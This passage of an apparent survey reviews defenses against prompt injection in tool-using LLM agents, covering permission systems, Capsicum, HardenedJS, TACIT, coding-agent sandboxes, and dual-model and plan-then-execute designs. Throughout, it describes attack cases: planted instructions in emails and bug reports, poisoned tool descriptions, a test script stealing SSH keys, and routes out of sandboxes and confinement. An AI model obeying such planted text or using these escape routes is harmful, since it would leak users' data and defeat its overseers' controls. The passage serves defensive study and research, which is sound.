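There may also be more than one smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose among them, without discussing whether the best answer is unique. Suppose one scope lets an agent read and rename files, while another lets it read and delete them. Either is enough for reading, and neither contains the other. If cost is the number of methods a scope allows, the two cost the same, although most users would much prefer the first. Developers can substitute a cost model that reflects this preference.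 Even then, MiniScope can't stop an agent from misusing a scope it has been granted, such as by sending an email to the wrong person.

### Deciding which source may fill in each detail

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, start from the observation that a user's request rarely contains everything a permission needs. Their system, IntentCap, combines four sources and lets each fill in only certain fields:

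- *User intent* supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- *Workflow instructions*, such as a company procedure, supply the steps.
- *Tool schemas* supply the available operations and their arguments.
- *The runtime environment*, which includes files and tool results, supplies observed values.

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results as an issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. A model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission to create one issue there. Ordinary software checks that the repository's name comes from the user and that the lease doesn't exceed what the user authorized. The PDFs may supply text for the issue, but the software rejects a lease for `attacker/repo` if that name came from one of them. Even an attacker who fully controls the model that proposes the leases can't get around this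 check.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one, IntentCap wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied (94%). This is good evidence that keeping the sources separate matters. But replayed events can't show how an agent or an attacker would respond to a refusal, and Zheng and colleagues leave tests of complete attacks for future work. IntentCap also takes the user's authority from structured selections, such as chosen files and named destinations, which a casual request may not include.

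*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives more of this work to a model that sees only the user's request and reviewed tool definitions. The model writes a plan that lists the permitted tools, the number of uses and the source of each argument. Sensitive values must come from the request or a specified tool result, while the agent can choose harmless ones. This helps with the bill stored in a file, which AgentCap handled poorly, because ToolFence can require the account number to come from the file the user named. An account number in an unrelated message then won't work, but one planted in the bill itself still would.

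ToolFence enforces the plan with a Petri net, a model of a process in which places hold tokens and an action can happen only when the right tokens are present. Suppose the user authorizes one payment of $100 to BillPay. ToolFence puts a token with those details in the place for authority. Tool results go into a separate place for data and can't create authority tokens. If the agent tries to pay Mallory instead because of a planted message, no authority token matches and ToolFence blocks the call. The payment to BillPay uses up its token, so the agent can't repeat it.

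ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model that Li and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, while utility without attacks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B from 5.1% to 24.0%.

### PACE and the effects of a call

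*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks what a call would do as well as which tool it uses. It breaks each call into effects, such as writing to a particular resource, and compares them with the authority in the user's request. A second check looks for paths by which secrets or untrusted data could reach a harmful effect.

They tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. In 79 comparisons, each covering one group of attacks on one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62, tied for the lowest in 14, and did worse than another defense in three. It reduced utility by at most three points on the full benchmarks. In a small adaptive search, an attacker that refined its attempts on 30 AgentDojo cases succeeded in 21 without a defense and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against PACE extends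 to 11.4%, and the search covered only goals outside the user's authority.

These results are weak evidence of whether a model can write good permissions, because ordinary code derived the authority from the request, using policies written for each benchmark and frozen before the final runs. PACE's formal guarantees also apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the call's effects are authorized, which made it much more usable. In a test of PACE's components on a smaller set of tasks, the path check alone cut AgentDojo utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the full system lowered it only to 67.2%.

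### Hiding risky tools

The systems above refuse calls that the model has already proposed. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead hide risky tools from the model until it needs them. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, uses a description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. It searches for a chain of tools that leads to the goal and has the lowest score:

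score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

Risk is 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for something like a payment or an outgoing email. A larger λ makes the method accept a longer chain to avoid a risky tool. The method shows the model only the tools for the next step and hides a risky tool until a trusted step has authorized its use.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize Dana's email about the budget. The task doesn't need `send_email`, so the agent never gets that tool and a planted instruction can't make it send anything. The protection is weaker if the user asks the agent to reply. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, reading Dana's email confirms the recipient and makes `send_email` available. The agent may get the tool just after reading a planted instruction, and the method doesn't check whom it writes to.

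The benchmark, RiskGate, has 182 tasks, 80 of which tempt the agent to use a risky tool too early. Iyer and Babu planted three versions of an instruction in each of those 80 tasks and tested seven models. Every model made the forbidden call in 25% of the trials with an earlier method that did not account for risk, and none made it with gating.

The rates are identical because the earlier method exposed the forbidden tool in a quarter of the tasks, and the test software required the models to choose a tool where possible. The results confirm that a model can't call a hidden tool, but they don't measure how often it would misuse a visible one in ordinary work. RiskGate also supplies each task's goal in a form software can read, so it doesn't test how well a system translates free text into that form.

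Gating blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool when λ was 0.5, and none when λ was 2. The protection fails if planted text can forge the authorization.

### Is a model deciding authority again?

A second language model can be used to decide which calls an agent may make, even when the agent's own model can't reliably choose them. The usual justification is that the second model decides before an attacker can influence it. It receives the user's request but no emails or web pages, and text planted in those can't change how software enforces its decision. The best evidence for this comes from Progent. When Shi and colleagues kept its first policy fixed throughout the task, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%, compared with 39.9% without a defense.

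But the second model can still make mistakes without an attacker's help, as the MiniScope tests showed. An attacker's text may also reach it through the user's request. Shi and colleagues treat that request as safe, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste in text from a web page. IntentCap doesn't let pasted documents grant authority.

Attackers can also influence the policy through tool descriptions, because Progent's model reads them before it writes the first policy. In PACE's evaluation of Progent on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, the most successful group of attacks worked between 8.8% and 46.4% of the time, depending on the model. ToolFence avoids this by giving its planning model only reviewed tool definitions.

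**Vague requests.** Suppose a user writes, "Sort out my bills," without naming a payee or an amount. A cautious model might allow no payments, while a permissive one might allow payments to anyone. Deciding on permissions early doesn't help, because the missing details are in documents the model hasn't seen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a task into permissions can be ambiguous, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

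A precise request can also be wrong. In one ToolFence test, the user's request said the attacker's account number belonged to a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the payments because the number came from the user.

**Needs discovered midway.** In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy can allow little more than finding that email. The email asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, which requires new permissions. One of those messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission. The agent has therefore read the attacker's text before its permissions are settled. The solver can identify both changes as expansions, but it can't determine which one the user would want.

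A system could refuse every expansion of permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before it reads any of the project's files, and its sub-agents get their permissions within that limit. This gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but it depends on correctly predicting what the task will need. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's procedure for adding permissions, utility under attack on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was worse than with no defense.

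PACE's results on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to adapt its plan, show how much the choice of tasks can matter. With Qwen-3.8-27B, utility fell from 63.39% to 60.54% on the full benchmark, but from 66.7% to 33.3% on the smaller set used to test PACE's components.

Another option is to ask the user. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but many AgentDojo tasks state their goals clearly from the start. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The user might also approve the wrong change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent to relax its rules, and the solver can't prevent this if the user approves the expansion.

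In ToolFence, a second model reviews the proposed call and decides whether the user's task needs it. This reviewing model doesn't read the agent's whole conversation, but an attacker may have influenced the call it is judging. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack across several records, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to attackers making a harmful action look like a necessary step, which led the reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions.

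## Confining the code that an agent writes and runs

Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, do much of their work through one general tool that runs commands on the user's computer. This makes checks on tool calls less useful. Suppose an agent working on a JavaScript project proposes `npm test`, the usual command for running the project's tests. A policy can approve that command, but the command runs whatever program the project's files specify. If an attacker has added code to that program that sends the user's SSH key to a website, the approved command runs that code too.

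The test program has ambient authority because it runs under the user's account. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that code an agent generates can reach the files, credentials and network available to its environment. An operating system or a programming language can remove this authority from the program, so that security depends less on predicting what a command will do.

### Capsicum

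Capsicum adds capabilities to Unix. Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented the design in *Capsicum* in 2010, and FreeBSD has included it since version 9.0. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then calls `cap_enter()` to enter capability mode. From then on, the operating system refuses any request that identifies its target by a system-wide name, such as a full file path, a network address or another program's ID number. The program keeps the file descriptors it already holds and can receive more from other programs. According to FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page, dated January 2026, a program can't leave capability mode, and any program it starts is in capability mode too.

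A descriptor can also refer to a directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the program can use it to open `libc.so.7` but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`. The original design refused every path containing `..`, because two cooperating programs might otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and reach files outside the permitted directory.

An ordinary file descriptor opened only for reading still lets a program do more than read, such as change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore attaches a list of permitted operations to each descriptor. A program can remove operations from this list but not add any, which is a form of attenuation.

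Watson and colleagues tested the design on existing software. The program tcpdump, which displays network traffic, opens its data source and then reads from it in a loop. Adding two lines before the loop put it in capability mode. But it could still read the user's key presses through a terminal descriptor it had inherited. It also could no longer look up internet names, because the lookup code didn't open its settings file until after the switch. Both problems could be fixed. The compression program gzip needed 409 new lines. One part now opens the input and output files and passes their descriptors to a confined part that does the compression, much as the user of Hardy's repaired compiler passed it the debugging file.

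An agent's program could run in the same way, with a descriptor for the project directory and nothing else. The line that steals the SSH key would then fail, but many ordinary development tools would fail too, because they open their libraries and settings by full path. Even starting another program normally requires its path. Capsicum suits programs adapted to it, but a coding agent needs to run whatever the project already uses.

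### Code that starts with no access

A programming language can impose similar limits on code inside a single program. HardenedJS is a restricted form of JavaScript, and Endo is an open-source project with tools for running programs in it. In an ordinary JavaScript program on a server, any piece of code can load the standard file library and open any file that the program's account can open. HardenedJS runs untrusted code in a compartment, which has no file or network functions unless the surrounding program passes them in. It also freezes the built-in objects that all code shares. Otherwise, untrusted code could replace the function that adds an item to a list and read what other code adds to its lists.

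A developer who wants an agent's code to summarize some notes can pass the compartment an object with a single function, `readNotes()`. The agent's code can call this function but can't open any other file, because it has no function that accepts a file name. Under the object-capability rules described earlier, the agent's code receives its references by endowment.

But if the developer also passes in a function that sends email, the compartment doesn't stop the code from emailing the notes to anyone the function allows.

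### Capture checking in Scala 3

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that confines an agent's code using a compiler that tracks how the code uses its capabilities. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The agent sends it short programs written in Scala 3, and TACIT runs each one only if the compiler accepts it.

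The check relies on types, the descriptions a compiler uses to decide which values can go where. In Scala 3, a type can include a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value may use. A function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, which means it takes text, returns no useful result, and may use `f`. The type `String -> Unit`, with no capture set, describes a pure function, which holds no capabilities and so can't write to a file or send anything over the network.

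TACIT uses this to protect secrets. The operator designates certain folders as classified, and files read from them arrive in a wrapper that the agent's code can't open. The code can only ask the wrapper to apply a pure function to the contents, using an operation called `map`, and the result stays wrapped. This example is a simplified version of one from the tests:

```scala
val key = readClassified("/secrets/github.txt")
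key.map(k => k.trim)       // accepted
key.map(k => println(k))   // rejected
```

The second line removes spaces from around the key. The third would print the key, and printed output goes back to the agent's model on a company's servers. Printing requires a capability, so the function isn't pure and `map` can't accept it. The compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and TACIT runs none of the code. The agent receives the error and can try again.

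The agent can still work with secrets it never sees. For example, it can send a classified document to a separate, trusted model and get back a summary that is also wrapped. When the agent prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`.

Capture checking also limits how long access lasts. A call such as `requestFileSystem("/data")` provides a capability for one block of code. If the agent tries to keep access by returning a function that opens a file later, the compiler rejects the function because its capture set would include the expired capability. Redell's forwarders required an owner to plan for revocation, but these grants end automatically.

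Ordinary Scala has features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as casts, which tell it to treat a value as a different type. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Researchers have published machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves type safety for an extension that distinguishes capabilities by kind. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs such a proof.

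*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same compiler to programs with gaps for a model to fill. Code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

### What TACIT stopped and what it cost

Odersky and colleagues built a test around a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and added 11 tasks in which the user directly asked for secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. Each model attempted all 131 cases with and without the wrapper.

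| Model | Leaks without wrapper | Leaks with wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed without wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 | 0 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. Planted instructions succeeded only three times, all against MiniMax M2.5, so they were a weak test of prompt injection. The stronger argument for TACIT is that the compiler applies the same rule however persuasive the attack is. Sonnet's large gain in completed tasks may be an artifact, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

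The team also ran two models on AgentDojo. One of 1,926 attack attempts succeeded, and only because the agent, which had booked the right hotel, quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. But according to the agent's instructions for these tests, side effects inside `map` run immediately, which suggests that its code could send money or email from there. If so, much of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the agent's model rather than from the compiler.

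On AgentDojo with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of Workspace tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. CaMeL, a system in which the model writes its plan as a program, completed 81.4% and 68.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT was slightly behind in Workspace and far ahead in Travel, where CaMeL completed almost no tasks. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' utility as comparable, which is generous given the o4-mini-high results.

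Writing Scala didn't in itself seem to burden the models much. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, which Odersky and colleagues attribute to clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. At most 7.9% of any model's programs in these tests needed another attempt at compiling. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved five fewer problems with TACIT (41.7%) than without it (43.3%). Compiling typically takes less than a second per program, and *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking took up less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

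### How code escapes confinement

Shell commands can bypass TACIT's checks because Scala's compiler can't check programs written in other languages. TACIT lets agents run outside commands from an approved list, and its documentation includes an example that permits `python`. A Python program can open any file the account can open, so allowing it restores most of the ambient authority that TACIT removed. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the Scala build tool `sbt`. But `sbt` runs code from the project's build files, which a coding agent may be able to edit. They also recommend an operating system sandbox for sensitive work, which seems essential if the agent can run build tools.

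Capsicum can't protect the SSH key if the program already holds a descriptor for the user's whole home directory when it enters capability mode. The FreeBSD manual for `cap_enter()` calls finding the least access a program needs "a tricky process" and warns that programs also inherit other things, such as the contents of memory. In TACIT, the agent's code itself requests access to a directory, commands or websites, so the operator has to make sure that the library refuses excessive requests. The operator must also put every secret in a classified folder, because a password in an ordinary settings file gets no wrapper.

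Some library code needs features that safe mode forbids. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts it without checking. If the library is not actually safe, an agent's code may be able to leak secrets through it, even though the agent's code compiles. Side channels remain even when the libraries are correct. For example, code could run slowly if a password starts with "a" and quickly otherwise, revealing a little of the password each time.

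### What coding agents' sandboxes do by default

Codex and Claude Code use sandboxes that work with ordinary development tools. Programs can still open files by name, but the operating system refuses some of the names. Both products use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the limits also apply to any program that a command starts. This table gives the defaults for agents running on the user's own computer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's documentation:

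| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user runs `/sandbox` |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The current folder and its subfolders |
| What commands can read | Almost everything the user can | Almost everything the user can |
| Network | Off | Only domains the user has approved |

OpenAI's page doesn't say which files commands can read, but *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that the macOS policy for Codex's usual mode lets them read any file. So the malicious test program may be able to read the SSH key in either product. Codex prevents it from posting the key because the network is off, and Claude Code does so unless the program can use an approved domain. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can let code send data out. Claude Code's network filter also relies on the domain name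 that a program provides, so a program may be able to disguise a connection to an unapproved destination.

A sandbox doesn't control what information reaches the agent's own model. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent can read a private file and send its contents to a model in the cloud using only operations the sandbox permits.

Claude Code's sandbox has several other gaps. If it can't start, perhaps because some software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed this setting. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can retry it outside, normally with the user's approval. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. The sandbox also covers only commands, not Claude Code's built-in file tools or MCP servers. For users who want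 the same limits on those, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container.

Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with one option, nicknamed `--yolo`. OpenAI doesn't allow this in its own managed setup, which requires a sandbox and restricts the websites Codex can reach. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the project's software, then deletes them before the agent starts, so a planted instruction can't get the agent to use them.

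Commands in both sandboxes can edit the project, since that is the agent's job. Codex makes a few sensitive folders read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history and can contain scripts that run automatically. Anthropic warns against letting commands write to the files that configure the user's terminal, because code placed there could later run outside the sandbox. If a planted instruction gets the agent to add a malicious line to the project's ordinary source code, the sandbox may contain it during testing, but the line will have the user's full authority when they next run the project from their terminal.

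## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A sandbox limits what a misled model can do, but the model that holds the tools still reads the planted instruction. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), software developer Simon Willison proposes keeping untrusted text away from that model. He divides the agent into two language models and a piece of ordinary software, which he calls the controller. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues call it the orchestrator in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025).

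| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request and the names of stored results | Request tool calls, including calls to the quarantined model |
| Quarantined model | The untrusted data it has to process | Return an answer |
| Orchestrator | Everything | Run the tools, start both models, store results and show them to the user |

Willison tells developers to assume the quarantined model could act against the user's interests at any moment. The design is meant to stay safe even then, because that model has no tools.

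### An address the privileged model never sees

Suppose a user writes, "Tell the caterer there will be 40 of us. Her address is in her last message." Anyone could have written that message, so the agent handles it like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the caterer's last message. The orchestrator fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only that the step is done.
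2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the email address in `$VAR1`.
3. The orchestrator replaces `$VAR1` with the message itself and sends the question to the quarantined model. It stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model calls `send_email` with `$VAR2` as the recipient and "There will be 40 of us" as the text.
5. The orchestrator replaces `$VAR2` with the address and sends the email.

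If the message also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't send anything. The privileged model can send email but never reads the instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to analyze this pattern for agents whose sequence of steps is already fixed. In the paper's formal model, a planted instruction can't add a tool call and can only make the quarantined model's answer wrong.

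`$VAR2` is a little like a capability because it is an opaque reference that the privileged model can pass to a tool but can't open. Unlike a capability, it grants no permission. The permission to send email still comes from the user's mail login, which would work with any other address in the variable, so the agent keeps its ambient authority even though the design hides untrusted text from the model that acts.

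### What an attacker can still change

The attacker can choose the value inside the variable. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from Google DeepMind researchers that showed him this flaw. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes adds an instruction that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then makes the calls the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker. The DeepMind system, CaMeL, adds checks on where each value came from.

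The attacker can also influence longer texts. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks it to write a reply, and sends the reply. A planted instruction makes the quarantined model quote the notes. Dongol also analyzes a version that marks anything computed from the notes as private and refuses to send it. This stops the leak but also blocks the honest reply. A developer could leave the notes out in this example because the honest reply doesn't depend on them, but that wouldn't work for a reply that has to draw on them.

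Asking the user to check the reply gives limited protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a misled quarantined model could hide private data in invisible characters or write instructions aimed at the agents of the user's coworkers.

Even when a task produces only a summary for the user to read, that summary can be false or manipulative. Willison gives the example of a summary that contains scrambled private data, along with a promise that the user will see a funny picture of a monkey if they paste the data into a certain website. He would also restrict links and images, because just displaying an image can send data to the site that hosts it.

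Malicious instructions can also arrive in the user's own request, since the privileged model treats any text pasted into the request as trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the request once the agent no longer needs it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, delete the message, and write its answer from the search results alone. An instruction in the message to offer a huge discount would be gone before the chatbot wrote the answer, though it could still affect the search.

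### Map-reduce and restricted answers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a narrower form of the design, which they call map-reduce after a method for splitting large computations. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among her files and email them to accounting. An ordinary agent would read all the files, and an instruction in any of them could make it send other files to an attacker.

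In the map step, a separate quarantined model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. In the reduce step, the agent collects the files marked yes, and another model, which must work from the answers without reading the files, writes and sends the email. At worst, a malicious file is sent to accounting, which the attacker could also have achieved by submitting a real invoice. A malicious file can't affect the answer for any other file, because each quarantined model reads only one.

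The yes-or-no format matters because the privileged model can safely read the answer. Willison's original proposal already made this exception for answers that software can check against a fixed list of categories. A yes has no meaning apart from the question, which the attacker didn't write. The same is true of a number or a choice from a list the developer wrote. None of these formats lets the attacker supply the words needed for an instruction, such as one to forward an inbox.

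Even a short piece of free text can be risky. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could convert outside documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that this is safe. He suggests that an attacker might choose the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which has 29 characters and refers to a command that deletes files.

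Restricted answers can still be wrong. If an agent screens job applications by having a separate model extract each candidate's years of experience, an instruction planted in a résumé can inflate that candidate's figure but can't lower anyone else's.

### When the agent has to react to what it can't read

Opaque variables work for the caterer's address because the privileged model can use the address without reading it. They are little use to an agent that has to fix a bug described in a stranger's report, because the privileged model can't work out what to fix if the report is hidden in a variable.

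*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 232 problems from SWE-bench Lite, using bug reports with planted instructions to create or delete a file. With GPT-5.2, an undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. A strict dual-model version, in which nothing could pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one, carried out no attacks and fixed no bugs. Bug fixing is close to the worst possible task for this design, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like emailing the caterer.

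Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model send whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists. They built three agents that have to react to untrusted text:

| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% to 22.4% | 31.7% to 0% |
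| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | Suggested meeting times from a fixed list | 90.0% to 91.0% | 63.0% to 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The type of bug, with the numbers of suspect files and lines | 68.3% to 45.0% | 98.9% to 0% |

The shopping agent uses the median score, so one hostile review among many has little effect. In the bug-fixing agent, a planner that sees only the restricted answers writes three possible plans, and a model that has read the bug report picks one by returning its number. This agent fixed about a third fewer bugs with the defense than without it, probably because real bug reports contain information that line numbers can't convey.

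The attacks in these tests were simple, but the zeros don't depend much on that, since the format leaves no room for a planted instruction. The attacker can still mislead the agent, for example by getting it to look for the bug in the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues count this as misinformation rather than prompt injection and don't try to prevent it. They also needed considerable trial and error to choose the right fields for the bug-fixing agent.

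### Asking questions about a hidden web page

Jacob and colleagues chose the fields for each agent in advance, whereas *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its questions as it works. The system replaces web page text that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as comments and reviews, with labeled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the text behind any placeholder, but must specify whether the answer will be a yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list.

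An agent that asked enough questions could spell out the hidden text letter by letter, including any planted instructions. The system therefore limits the agent to five questions per placeholder and ten options per list. Five answers carry at most 5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 17 bits, enough for about three letters.

On 100 tasks on specially built websites, three models did about as well with this system as without it, but the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with it. The researchers also tried 41 types of task on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agents gave up on four, all of which required free text such as a contributor's name. When the user could approve text answers one at a time, the agents regained all the lost utility. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4, strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defense and never when the text was covered.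 When the system wrongly trusted only the field containing the attack, they succeeded 6% of the time.

An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into giving false answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to her project `dotfiles`. The project names are hidden from the agent, so it goes down the list, asking the quarantined model whether each one is `dotfiles`, and stops at the first yes. If an attacker has added a project whose name misleads the quarantined model into answering yes, the agent could invite Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every project and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

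### Letting some text through

Willison called his own design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. Some later systems deliberately let such text through to regain usefulness.

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent divides the work between two agents. In the bug-fixing tests, one agent reads the bug report, follows the other's progress, and can send it a hint of up to 100 characters at each step about what to do next. The other agent can run commands but never sees the report. Hu and colleagues expect 100 characters to be too few to mislead a strong model, and they add a detector that blocks suspicious hints. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, but cost about twice as much to run. The standard attacks all failed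 against it.

The researchers then tried a stronger attack, using another model to search for persuasive hints and planting an instruction in the bug report that told the reading agent to copy one of them word for word. When they tested the copying step separately, the reading agent complied every time. In full runs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the attack succeeded in 11 (4.7%). They repeated those 11 cases five times each and the attack never succeeded again, so they put the successes down to chance. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can file more than one bug report.

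Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent used the same model as Twin Agent but a different selection of problems, so its 45.0% is only roughly comparable with Twin Agent's 62.5%. Still, the gap suggests that short hints recover most of the utility that restricted answers lose, though they give up the guarantee.

Other systems pass on whole summaries. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a defense it calls dual-LLM, in which the privileged model reads the quarantined model's summary of each tool result. The quarantined model is told not to repeat anything that looks like an instruction, but an instruction planted in a tool result could lead it to ignore that order. Willison's rule against passing on unfiltered output is meant to prevent this.

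In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a similar split on an open-source agent platform. A reader summarizes emails, and an actor that can send email sees only the summaries. They used 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Only two still worked after the split, and none did when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields. With the fixed fields but no split, 92 worked.

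These figures probably overstate how well the design works. Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already succeeded, and some might have failed on a second try even without a defense. One of the fixed fields holds free text, and planted content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. The actor didn't act on it, but Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written to survive a summary, such as the copying instruction that worked reliably on Twin Agent's reader.

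## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

A developer can also prevent untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent takes by having the model choose every action before it reads any of that text. In this design, called plan-then-execute, the model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls, and the agent then works through the list. Results from earlier calls can supply values for later ones, but they can't add a call.

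Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant commits to two calls:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The blank is for the text of the email, which the model writes after reading the calendar. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a meeting invitation containing an instruction to forward her inbox to another address. The plan has no call that reads the inbox, and the model chose the recipient before it saw the invitation, so the attack fails. But the invitation can still change what the email says, for example by making the agent leave out a meeting or tell John Doe that his employee has resigned.

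*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls the benefit of this design control-flow integrity, a software security term for keeping a running program on the paths its policy allows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes but can't add new ones.

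Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values passed to tool calls. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to plant an instruction. If the plan makes a bank transfer and takes the account number from a document, whoever wrote the document chooses where the money goes. A malicious tool description can also influence the plan, because the model reads the descriptions before it plans.

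### Why software has to enforce the plan

A model that writes a plan doesn't necessarily follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for tasks from four benchmarks. They then gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop that was free to ignore it. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every step in order, even if it took other actions in between.

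On three benchmarks, covering simulated household tasks, web navigation and software bugs, agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the fourth, another web benchmark, they followed it in 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 50% of plans with four or five steps but 5% of those with six or seven.

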